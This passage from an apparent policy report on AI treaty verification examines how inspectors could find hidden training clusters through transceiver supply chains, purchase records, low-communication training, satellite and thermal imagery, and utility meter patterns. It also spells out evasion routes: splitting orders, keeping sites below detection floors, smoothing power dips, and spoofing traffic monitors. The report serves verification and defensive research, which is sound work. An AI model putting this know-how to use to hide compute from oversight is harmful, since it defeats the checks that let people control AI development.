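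The parts inside a transceiver come from fewer companies. Each transceiver has a laser and a signal processor, which cleans up data distorted on the way through the circuit board. Li reports that the signal processors come mainly from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom. One common type of laser, the EML, is hard to make. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric hold about 72 percent of the EML market.

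Lasers need indium phosphide wafers because silicon emits little light. Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, reports that AI demand is keeping this material in short supply. Li cites industry data showing 2026 demand of 2.6 to 3 million wafers and effective capacity of about 750,000. A monitor could ask wafer makers who receives the wafers, but the wafers are several steps from the finished module. A monitor also couldn't easily estimate the number of transceivers from the number of lasers, because some modules have a laser for each data lane, while newer designs share one laser among several lanes.

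Switch chips would be easier to count. Broadcom and NVIDIA are leading designers, and NVIDIA also makes InfiniBand switches and network cards. The fastest switch chips are large logic dies from advanced fabs, so a wafer balance could cover them along with the processors. But even the generous version of cluster A needs only about 1,000 switches, and sharing ports reduces that to fewer than 80.

Cignal AI estimates that companies shipped over 42 million transceivers with speeds of 400 gigabits per second or more in 2025. Its *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) estimates almost 20 million for the first quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, cluster A would need at most about a third of one day's shipments for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest version of cluster A would have 130,000 cards. If each card had its own port on 64-port switches,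 the network would need a fourth tier and about a million transceivers, or 5 percent of that quarter's shipments.

### Serial numbers and sales records

Each transceiver has a small memory that stores its maker, model and serial number, and the switch reads these data when someone plugs the module in. Sellers of compatible modules often rewrite the data so that another company's switch will accept the module, so a transceiver's serial number is much weaker evidence than an ID burned into a processor at the fab. A network card has a unique address from its maker, but software can make the card use a different one.

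Makers and distributors keep sales records, but no international register appears to combine them. Governments keep some records of product models. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, must authorize new models before companies can import them. Its authorizations show which products may enter the country, but not who owns each unit. The commission was reportedly drafting a ban on new Chinese transceivers in August 2026.

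Treaty inspectors could require companies to report sales of network equipment, but they would have to decide which speeds to cover. An operator could buy older 100-gigabit equipment, which cloud companies replace as they upgrade, and use several slow links in place of each fast one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and chips are closer to the activity that a treaty regulates. Network equipment has a broader supply chain and is less closely tied to that activity.

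Counting transceivers may also become less useful as co-packaged optics becomes more common. This design puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip, so the switch needs no plug-in transceivers. Cignal AI expects only modest use in 2026 but tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Inspectors would then have to count switches, or the separate laser modules that supply the light.

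At declared sites, inspectors can get much better evidence from the network itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the work an operator has declared. Inspectors have to find a network before they can tap it, so the paper treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task.

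### What a suspicious purchase looks like

Cloud companies buy the same switches and transceivers for websites, storage and business software, so their orders can look like orders for an AI cluster. But AI now seems to account for most of the demand by value. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts sales of AI-focused transceivers at $16.5 billion in 2025, while Cignal AI's total for all data-center optics is just over $19 billion. The exact share is uncertain because the two firms may define the market differently. If most buyers of fast transceivers are building lawful AI data centers, a monitor can't treat a large order as suspicious just because it is for AI.

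Shortages could make a new buyer more noticeable. Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption* predicted that laser supply would improve by the middle of 2026. But Lumentum's chief executive has since said that its optoelectronic products are sold out through early 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. Li reports that some customers reserve key parts one or two years ahead. If a company with no known data center asked a manufacturer for 50,000 transceivers, it would be competing with the largest cloud companies for them, and the manufacturer would probably want to know who it was.

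The operator could avoid that conversation by buying smaller lots from several sellers. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026) reports that shortages have pushed cloud companies to use five to seven suppliers instead of their usual two or three. Splitting orders is therefore normal, and a monitor would need records from all the suppliers to add up one customer's purchases. The cost wouldn't reveal the operator either. Cignal AI's figures for early 2026 imply an average price of less than $400 per transceiver, so the generous version of cluster A would need at most about $30 million worth.

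Unusual combinations of purchases are more informative than large totals. A film studio's rendering servers mostly work on separate frames and exchange little data, so they don't need a 400-gigabit port for each graphics card. An order for thousands of graphics cards with thousands of fast network cards would suggest that the buyer wanted the graphics cards to work together. The buyer might still be running a lawful AI service. Also, a cluster in which eight graphics cards share a port would look less unusual.

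For cluster B, the most revealing purchase would be the MemoryX and SwarmX units, which an operator needs for training but not for running a model already stored on the wafers. Cerebras is the only supplier of these units, so inspectors could check its records for customers who said they wanted inference but bought them anyway. An operator could try to build substitutes from ordinary servers, but it would also have to write the software to coordinate them.

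A state that controls a large cloud company may not need to make a suspicious purchase. If the company bought a million transceivers for lawful data centers, it could divert the 34,000 needed for a well-run cluster A and record them as spares. Inspectors could compare the company's purchases with the equipment installed at its declared sites, but to detect the diversion they would have to know its normal stock of spares to within about 3 percent of the order.

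## Training across slow links

The estimates of switches and transceivers assume that chips across the whole cluster exchange data at every training step. In low-communication training, groups of chips instead work separately and exchange updates rarely. Each group still needs fast links between its own chips, but the groups can be in different buildings and communicate over the internet. An operator who trained this way would need much less network equipment and could keep each site small.

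### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, from Google DeepMind. Every group starts with a complete copy of the same model and repeats four steps:

1. The group takes a fixed number of ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
2. It subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives its total change.
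3. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
4. Each group applies the average to the starting weights as if it were a single gradient, and begins again from the result.

The fourth step also uses momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the current one. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with eight groups and found that it performed as well as one trained in the ordinary way, while needing 500 times less communication. The groups still work best on fast hardware, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) recommends that each copy train on chips in one place with fast links between them.

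The baseline cluster for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP trains about 23 copies of a model with 290 billion parameters. In ordinary training, each copy sends about 1.1 terabytes every six seconds to average its gradients with the others. If the copies shared their parameter changes only every 500 steps, each would send the same amount once every 50 minutes.

Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block, rounded to 2 bits each. Recording each change's position takes another 12 bits, so the average is about 0.22 bits per parameter. Each group keeps most of what it left out and adds it to its next update.

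| Method, for a model of 290 billion parameters | Time between exchanges | Average upload per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6 seconds | 1,500 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo with 500 local steps | 50 minutes | 3 Gbit/s |
| 30 local steps, compressed | 3 minutes | 0.35 Gbit/s |
| 500 local steps, compressed | 50 minutes | 0.02 Gbit/s |

The last row combines the compression used by Lidin and colleagues with rounds much longer than their 30 local steps, which might make the model worse. With this kind of compression, downloads are larger than uploads because each group fetches every other group's changes separately. With 23 copies of the model, each group would download 22 times as much as it uploads.

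### What developers have trained this way

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about half the computing that Scher and colleagues would ban. The run had up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which have HBM. The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so the chips were training 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a late-2024 run with a 10-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 82 percent.

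The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Each participant's compressed changes are about 2 gigabytes, so downloading them from 19 others would take about ten minutes. The participants may have had faster connections, or the limits may apply to each GPU. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been training just over 60 percent of the time.

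Time spent training is also only part of efficiency. The groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so they may learn less from each operation. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens in an ordinary data center. Llama 2 did better on some other tests. It also dates from 2023, and training data has improved since then, which could hide a loss caused by the slow links.

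Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters, is smaller but more relevant to cluster A. Pluralis Research trained it over 40 days in May and June 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). The company admitted only contributors with graphics cards, including the RTX 4090, the L40S and cluster A's RTX PRO 6000, none of which has HBM. It also supplied machines of its own. The eight that ran the first part of the model were rated at a combined 4,030 trillion operations per second, or 504 trillion each, which matches the RTX PRO 6000 exactly. Pluralis-8B was therefore probably trained entirely without HBM, so developers can pretrain a language model on graphics cards, at least at this size.

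The run took 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is enough to require supervision under the draft treaty but only 3 percent of the level at which the treaty would ban training. For the same rated computing capacity, the cards processed 63 percent as many tokens as a centralized H100 cluster training a similar model. In the run's most stable period, they averaged 24 percent of their peak speed. This is near the bottom of the range assumed for cluster A, but the cards were communicating over the internet. At any one time, the run had only about 40 H100-equivalents of capacity.

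A secret operator would have some advantages over these projects. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several clusters from training that depends on contributions from a community. Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B are community projects and had to cope with strangers who joined and left without warning; contributors' machines left the Pluralis run 607 times. A state or company with its own sites could choose identical hardware and keep it running.

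### The memory each group needs

In plain DiLoCo, every group of processors trains a complete copy of the model. Each group needs enough combined memory for the weights, gradients, optimizer state and activations, and adding more groups doesn't reduce the memory each one needs. An operator whose groups have too little memory has to make them larger, train a smaller model, or split each copy across several sites.

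Processors without HBM don't necessarily have less memory. The table shows how many of each processor would hold the 9.2 terabytes of working data for the 290-billion-parameter model. Cluster B is different because its weights, gradients and optimizer state, about 4.6 terabytes, fit in one 12-terabyte MemoryX unit outside the wafer.

| Processor | Memory per processor | Processors per group | Group's capacity in H100-equivalents |
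|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB of HBM | About 120 | About 120 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (cluster A) | 96 GB of GDDR | 96 | 43–49 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB of GDDR | About 380 | About 64 |
| WSE-3 with MemoryX (cluster B) | 12 TB of external DRAM | 1 | 13–16 |
| Cluster C's chip | Up to 1 TB of LPDDR | 9 | 9 |
| Groq's first chip | 230 MB of SRAM | 40,000 | About 7,600 |

Of the chips considered here, only Groq's needs more computing capacity per group than the H100. A complete group in cluster B or C could stay below the draft treaty's computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If undeclared, such a group would break the rules on its own only if the treaty counted MemoryX (for cluster B) or LPDDR (for cluster C) as accelerator memory. Low-communication training therefore makes the treaty's definition of memory much more important.

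Cluster A would need 5,700 to 13,000 cards for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 60 to 135 groups of 96, before any loss from low-communication training. Each group would fill 12 servers in a few neighboring racks. The operator could connect the servers in a group with copper cables and one switch, so it wouldn't need the thousands of optical transceivers in the previous estimates. But each group would be too large for an undeclared site, with about three times the computing capacity and seven times the memory that the treaty allows there.

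To stay below the memory limit, the operator could have only 13 cards at each site and would have to split each copy of the model across eight sites. Each site would hold about 11 of the model's 90 layers and pass its activations to the next, and gradients would come back the other way. Each message contains 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 kilobytes. The eight sites together would process about 6,000 to 12,000 tokens per second if slow links didn't hold them back, so a site in the middle would have to send about 3 to 6 gigabits per second continuously. The average American home connection uploads at 57 megabits per second, according to figures Rahman cites.

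Avraham and colleagues had the same problem because they split their model into seven parts. They changed the model so that its layers could write their results in only about 50 of 5,120 directions. Each site then sent about 50 numbers per token, which reduced the traffic by a factor of 100, and the next site could reconstruct the rest exactly. The same reduction would lower the bandwidth cluster A's sites need to about 30 to 60 megabits per second, which a good home connection could carry.

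Nobody has shown that this much compression works for a model of 290 billion parameters. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier public run across slow links, but its model had only 7.5 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a centralized run that had the same restriction on its layers, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the restriction hurts the model. They have good reason to expect larger models to suit slow links. Doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between sites but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so the chips have more time to send each byte.

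The operator could instead train a smaller model. Thirteen cards could hold one with about 39 billion parameters, or up to 78 billion if activations took almost no memory. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train the 78-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion tokens, 14 times the usual amount for its size. It would perform worse than a larger model trained with the same compute.

### MIRI's simulation of many small sites

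Rahman simulated how much an evader would have to spend to train on undeclared sites. Each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection, and the run can last about two years. The simulator multiplies several losses. The largest usually comes from averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart. Rahman compares this to two groups going down parallel valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them.

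The table gives the cheapest setups for three amounts of training. Efficiency is relative to the same chips in a single cluster.

| Training compute | Sites | Chips per site | Memory per site | Efficiency | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s | 2,304 GB | 37% | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 1,280 GB | 39% | $3.8 billion |

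Two sites are enough for the smallest run because the operator can wait two years and uses 8-bit arithmetic. The estimates for clusters A, B and C assume 100 days and 16-bit arithmetic, which together require about 15 times as many chips.

MIRI summarized this work in April 2026 and said that adding a memory limit would nearly double an evader's cost and require five times as many sites. The full paper, which Rahman published on May 28, still estimates five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, but puts the extra cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about 50 percent.

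The memory limit would have less effect on the other two runs. Sixteen H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which the limit allows, so the cheapest setups for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already comply. On these results, the limit wouldn't raise the cost of crossing the treaty's own 10²⁴ FLOP threshold.

All the hardware Rahman lists has HBM. Under a limit on all accelerator memory, cluster A would need about 2.4 times as many sites for the same number of cards, because each site could have 13 cards instead of 31.

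The simulation also bears on whether a treaty could safely exempt buildings with up to 200 graphics cards. A building that size could hold two copies of the 290-billion-parameter model, so the operator could use plain DiLoCo without splitting the model. Rahman's result for 34 sites suggests that the operator might lose more than half of the cards' useful output and need many more than 29 buildings. The added expense probably wouldn't be enough to make the exemption safe.

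The results for the largest runs are much less certain than those for the smallest. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. Under more pessimistic assumptions about compression, splitting each copy across eight sites would roughly halve the useful computing in a network of 2,000 sites. Covenant-72B is better evidence for the smallest run because it used almost half as much computing as that run, with about 20 groups.

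If these estimates are roughly right, inspectors would have trouble finding the network from its internet traffic. Rahman calculates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second at each site, and the traffic would be encrypted. Sites this small would probably also escape satellite searches. However, the operator would need people to install and maintain hundreds of sites, and any of those people could report the network.

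Finding one site might not stop the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version of the method in which groups don't have to wait for one another, so the rest can continue if one drops out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the suspected network.

### Capping traffic between declared servers

At declared sites, inspectors could limit how fast servers exchange data, which would allow inference but make large-scale training very slow. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea in July on two servers with two A100s each (*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, 2026). The A100s used PCI Express, like cluster A's cards, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the servers. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, supervised the project.

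Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Among the lawful uses, image generation came closest to training, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore set an alarm at 1 megabyte per second. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded this level, so a real system would need an exception for it.

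They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model using DiLoCo, with 500 local steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second that set off the alarm.

The experiment is weaker evidence for a hard cap, which would slow the traffic instead of reporting it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a cap of 1 megabyte per second to stop training from finishing in a reasonable time. This seems right for ordinary training, since sending 10 terabytes would take almost four months. But sending the 100 gigabytes from the DiLoCo run would take only about 28 hours.

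They also didn't test the compression that Lidin and colleagues used, which would reduce each exchange for this model to about 0.2 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, an exchange would take less than four minutes. For a model of 290 billion parameters, each copy would need more than two hours to upload its changes, and far longer to download the other copies' changes. A cap would therefore be more useful against large models than small ones.

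An operator could also falsify the reports, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and say that a real system would need more secure monitoring. They do not settle whether a cap would stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

A cap does not depend on the type of memory, so it could work on declared clusters of graphics cards or wafers as well as on GPUs with HBM. It would also make declared inference servers harder to use in a secret training run, so an operator would need more undeclared chips.

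But the experiment provides little evidence about finding a hidden cluster, because inspectors can't install monitors at a site they don't know about. From outside, they could see at most its internet traffic. Rahman's 40 megabits per second is 5 megabytes per second, five times the level that set off the alarm between two declared servers. On an ordinary internet connection, encrypted traffic at that rate could come from file backups or video calls.

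## Finding a cluster by its power and cooling

A cluster turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, whatever memory its chips use, because the chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. A 4-megawatt cluster gives off as much heat as about 2,700 household space heaters. The operator needs a large supply of electricity and a way to remove the heat, and both usually require equipment outside the building.

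Monitors could look for a cluster's power and cooling equipment in optical satellite images, or measure its heat with thermal sensors. With a utility's help, they could also check customers' electricity use or install meters that record how the load changes from second to second.

### Cooling equipment and substations

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for mapping large AI data centers lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid, although in China it is often inside its own building.

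The cooling units also give a rough idea of how much power the site uses. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, and then calculates

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

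Most estimates are less precise than that. When Epoch AI compared its model with other evidence, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values. Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same values, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch also once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

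One of the two case studies in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has about 200,000 GPUs and three visible substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third is about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which suggests a total of just over 300 megawatts. The utility later gave the planned supply as 300 megawatts. An estimate from the cooling equipment had a much wider range, 200 to 500 megawatts.

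The other case study follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but the images gave a better idea of progress than the announcement did.

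The analysts already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images good for tracking construction but poor for finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look generic. Epoch AI starts its searches mostly from news, company announcements and other databases. Its analysts found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers there. They find some sites by chance, such as Amazon and Microsoft data centers near a Meta site they were studying in Ohio.

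Epoch AI estimates that its database, built with this approach, includes 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The estimate was 15 percent in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But few of the owners of these sites were trying to hide them, and Epoch AI warns that it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. All of the example clusters would draw far less than that for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

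A monitor would have to search whole countries to find a site that nobody has mentioned. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so even at the lowest price, covering China once would cost about $144 million. A government with its own satellites could avoid this expense, but it would still have to examine all the images, probably mostly with software.

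### The detection floor

Joshua Clymer has built a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. They use 10 megawatts as a detection floor, the facility size below which a method stops finding clusters reliably.

The test is weak evidence for an exact detection rate. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret. If the sample had 20 large sites and the program normally missed one in ten, it would still find all 20 about 12 percent of the time. They also don't report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centers, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country.

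The four missed sites had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest site the method can detect could be anywhere in that range. Four misses also don't prove that the method is useless for the smallest sites, because a program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

Cooling equipment also gives a physical reason to expect a floor at about this size. Cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

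The operator of a 1-megawatt cluster would more likely use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100-kilowatt cluster would fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

However, this makes the floor depend on the operator's choice of cooling equipment. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Such a building could draw well over 10 megawatts without the visible fans that analysts rely on most. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

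Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on one analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies have better images and may be able to find smaller sites.

### The example clusters and the floor

With HBM, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would draw about 4 megawatts for 100 days. A cluster without HBM would reach the 10-megawatt floor only if it drew about 2.6 times as much power. Clusters A and C could reach it only near the top of their ranges, and those ranges probably overstate their power. Cluster B would draw 6 to 21 megawatts, so it is the most likely to cross the floor. It also needs colder water, which would probably mean more visible chillers.

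The clusters for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP all draw at most 2.1 megawatts, far below the floor, and those for 10²⁶ are all well above it. An operator could draw less power by using fewer chips for longer, but halving the power would double the time. The table gives the shortest run that would keep each cluster at or below 10 megawatts.

| Cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (H100) | 4 days | 38 days | 380 days |
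| A (graphics cards) | 4–13 days | 37–130 days | 370–1,300 days |
| B (wafer-sized processors) | 6–21 days | 56–210 days | 560–2,100 days |
| C (large die, ordinary memory) | 4–12 days | 38–120 days | 380–1,200 days |

An operator who could wait seven months could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on any version of these clusters while staying below the floor. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take over a year even in the best case, and an operator who needed it sooner would have to use a larger site or divide the cluster among several sites. If the true floor were 3.2 megawatts, every run in the table would take about three times as long.

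Dividing the cluster into small sites hides it very well from satellites. A site with 16 H100s, as in Rahman's simulation, would draw about 21 kilowatts, about as much as 17 average American homes use. No satellite could pick out such a site by its cooling equipment.

### Thermal images

Thermal sensors measure infrared radiation, which increases with the temperature of a surface. They work at night and can help show whether equipment is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit at Vineland, where all the cooling equipment across the roof was cold. The unit's reported startup date was October 2025, but SynMax concluded that it wasn't running yet.

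Arms-control researchers looking for uranium enrichment plants found that older satellites could detect heat only from very large buildings. Gaseous-diffusion plants use a great deal of electricity to pump hot uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) examined images from Landsat-5, an American satellite whose thermal pixels were 120 meters across, in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*.

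| Plant | Power per square meter | Result in Landsat-5 images |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States (diffusion) | 2.6 kW | Roofs clearly visible in March 1994, less so on a day in February 1991 |
| Lanzhou, China (diffusion) | 2.4 kW at full capacity | Not visible in February 1989 |
| Almelo, Netherlands (centrifuge) | 0.15–0.46 kW | No convincing signal in July 1992 |

Portsmouth typically drew about 1,000 megawatts. Even a plant that size was easier to detect on some days than others, possibly because wind cooled its roofs in the weaker image. The Lanzhou result is hard to interpret because the plant may have been idle. Its building was also only 60 meters wide, too narrow to fill a pixel. Almelo's centrifuges used far less electricity. Its building covered about 14,000 square meters, which implies a power draw of 2 to 6 megawatts, close to what the baseline cluster draws for a run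 of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A modern cluster concentrates its heat in a much smaller area. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, 10 megawatts in 2,000 square meters, a 4-megawatt cluster would need about 800 square meters. If its roof were 10°C warmer than the surroundings, the average temperature of a Landsat-5 pixel would rise by about 0.6°C, near the limit of what that sensor could measure. The average for a 60-meter Landsat-7 pixel would rise by 2.2°C, which is measurable, but sunlight, wind and roofing materials can easily cause differences this large between neighboring buildings.

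Newer sensors have much smaller pixels. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image, at 3.5-meter resolution, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image distinguishes working chillers and transformers from idle ones. At this resolution, about 65 pixels would cover an 800-square-meter building. But SatVu sells these images, and one image of a very large, well-known site is little evidence that its satellites could find a small, hidden one.

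Monitors could also compare images taken at different times of day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data center's temperature may stay within a narrow range because its chips run constantly. An office or shop would usually cool down after closing, but a cold-storage warehouse or an all-night bakery might not, so a steady temperature would be more useful for choosing among suspected sites than for finding them.

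### Utility records and look-alikes

A training cluster uses nearly the same amount of electricity day and night for months, while most offices and shops use much less at night. With utility records, a monitor could find the customers with high, steady loads and ask what they were doing. Water records might also help if the cluster used cooling towers, which would evaporate about 140,000 liters a day for a 4-megawatt cluster.

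Many lawful businesses have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which its authors consider an undercount. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each. Smelters, chip fabs, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock.

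Suppose monitors use satellite images and utility records to search for one secret 10-megawatt cluster. The numbers in the table are invented, although the number of data centers is within the published range. The last column assumes that 98 percent of data centers have registered with the treaty authority and leaves those out.

| Type of site | Number | Share the search flags | Sites on the list | Sites left after removing registered data centers |
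|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret cluster | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lawful data centers | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 18 |
| Cryptocurrency mines | 300 | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| Factories and other steady loads | 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 6,301 | | 1,151 | 269 |

The search has a 90 percent chance of flagging the cluster, but inspectors would have to visit almost 1,300 sites for each secret cluster they expected to find. The register reduces that number to about 300. If 98 percent of cryptocurrency mines had to register too, the number would fall to about 135, which an international agency could realistically inspect. Registering lawful sites could therefore help as much as a better satellite, provided that inspectors check what the registered sites contain.

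The same search would be far harder at 1 megawatt. The United States has about 6 million commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that 3 percent have central chillers, which would be about 180,000 buildings. If the search wrongly flagged 2 percent of those, it would produce 3,600 false alarms. Clymer's program also missed every small site it was tested on.

Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest facilities to distinguish from AI clusters because they also contain computers and have the same fans, transformers and substations outside. The specialized chips in a bitcoin mine can't train a model, but a thermal image doesn't show which chips produce the heat. An operator could replace some of the machines in an existing mine with AI hardware without changing its power use. Utility records might help distinguish the two, since many miners switch off when electricity is expensive,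 while an operator in the middle of a training run would prefer to keep the machines running.

### The pattern of a training run

Fast meters could record a pattern that monthly totals leave out. The processors in a training run all draw less power while they exchange gradients, so the whole cluster's power draw falls and rises with each step.

In the baseline cluster for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, each step has about six seconds of arithmetic and 0.2 seconds of communication. If each H100 draws 700 watts while it works and 300 while it waits, and the two phases don't overlap, the cluster's power would fall by about 1.2 megawatts every six seconds, almost a third of its total. A chatbot service doesn't have these regular drops in power, because its servers answer different users at different times.

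An ordinary utility meter can't record a power dip that lasts 0.2 seconds. Many meters report average use every 15 minutes, and each average would cover about 150 training steps. To catch the dip, a meter would have to take about ten readings a second. The best place for such a meter is on the line that feeds the cluster, and installing it there usually requires the cooperation of the utility or the operator.

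A meter at a regional substation might also detect the cluster if the training steps were regular. Suppose the electricity use of the other customers varies randomly by 2 megawatts from one step to the next. If an analyst lined up and averaged the readings from 600 steps, about an hour of training, the random variation would shrink by a factor of √600, to about 0.08 megawatts. A repeated dip of 1.2 megawatts would then stand out. But factories with stamping presses or welding robots also use power in regular cycles, as do some scientific simulations on supercomputers.

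Operators can remove the dips very cheaply. Filling the gap in each step takes

energy = change in power × duration = 1.2 megawatts × 0.2 seconds

or about 65 watt-hours, roughly what a laptop battery holds. A laptop battery couldn't deliver it fast enough, but capacitors in the servers' power supplies could. The operator could also have the chips do pointless arithmetic while they wait, or send gradients during the arithmetic so that there is no pause. Lawful operators have good reasons to do all this, since sudden swings can strain generators and the grid. A smooth load would therefore not be suspicious.

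Longer stoppages would be easier to notice. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, the baseline cluster would stop about 1.4 times a day and cluster A about three to six times. If all the chips in the baseline cluster idled for ten minutes before a restart, even a 15-minute meter could record a drop of about 20 percent. In a bitcoin mine, by contrast, one broken machine doesn't stop the others.

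The operator could hide these stoppages too. Covering a ten-minute drop of 1.2 megawatts takes about 190 kilowatt-hours, about the capacity of three electric-car batteries. Training methods that let the other groups continue when one fails would also make the drops smaller.

None of these patterns depends on HBM. The rhythm comes from how the processors share the work, and slower network links would make it more obvious. If eight of cluster A's cards shared a network port, each step could include two seconds of communication. If 5,700 cards each drew 300 watts less during those two seconds, the operator would need about 1 kilowatt-hour of storage to smooth the load, which is still very little. A cluster without HBM might stop slightly less often, because HBM errors are among the most common faults in GPU clusters.

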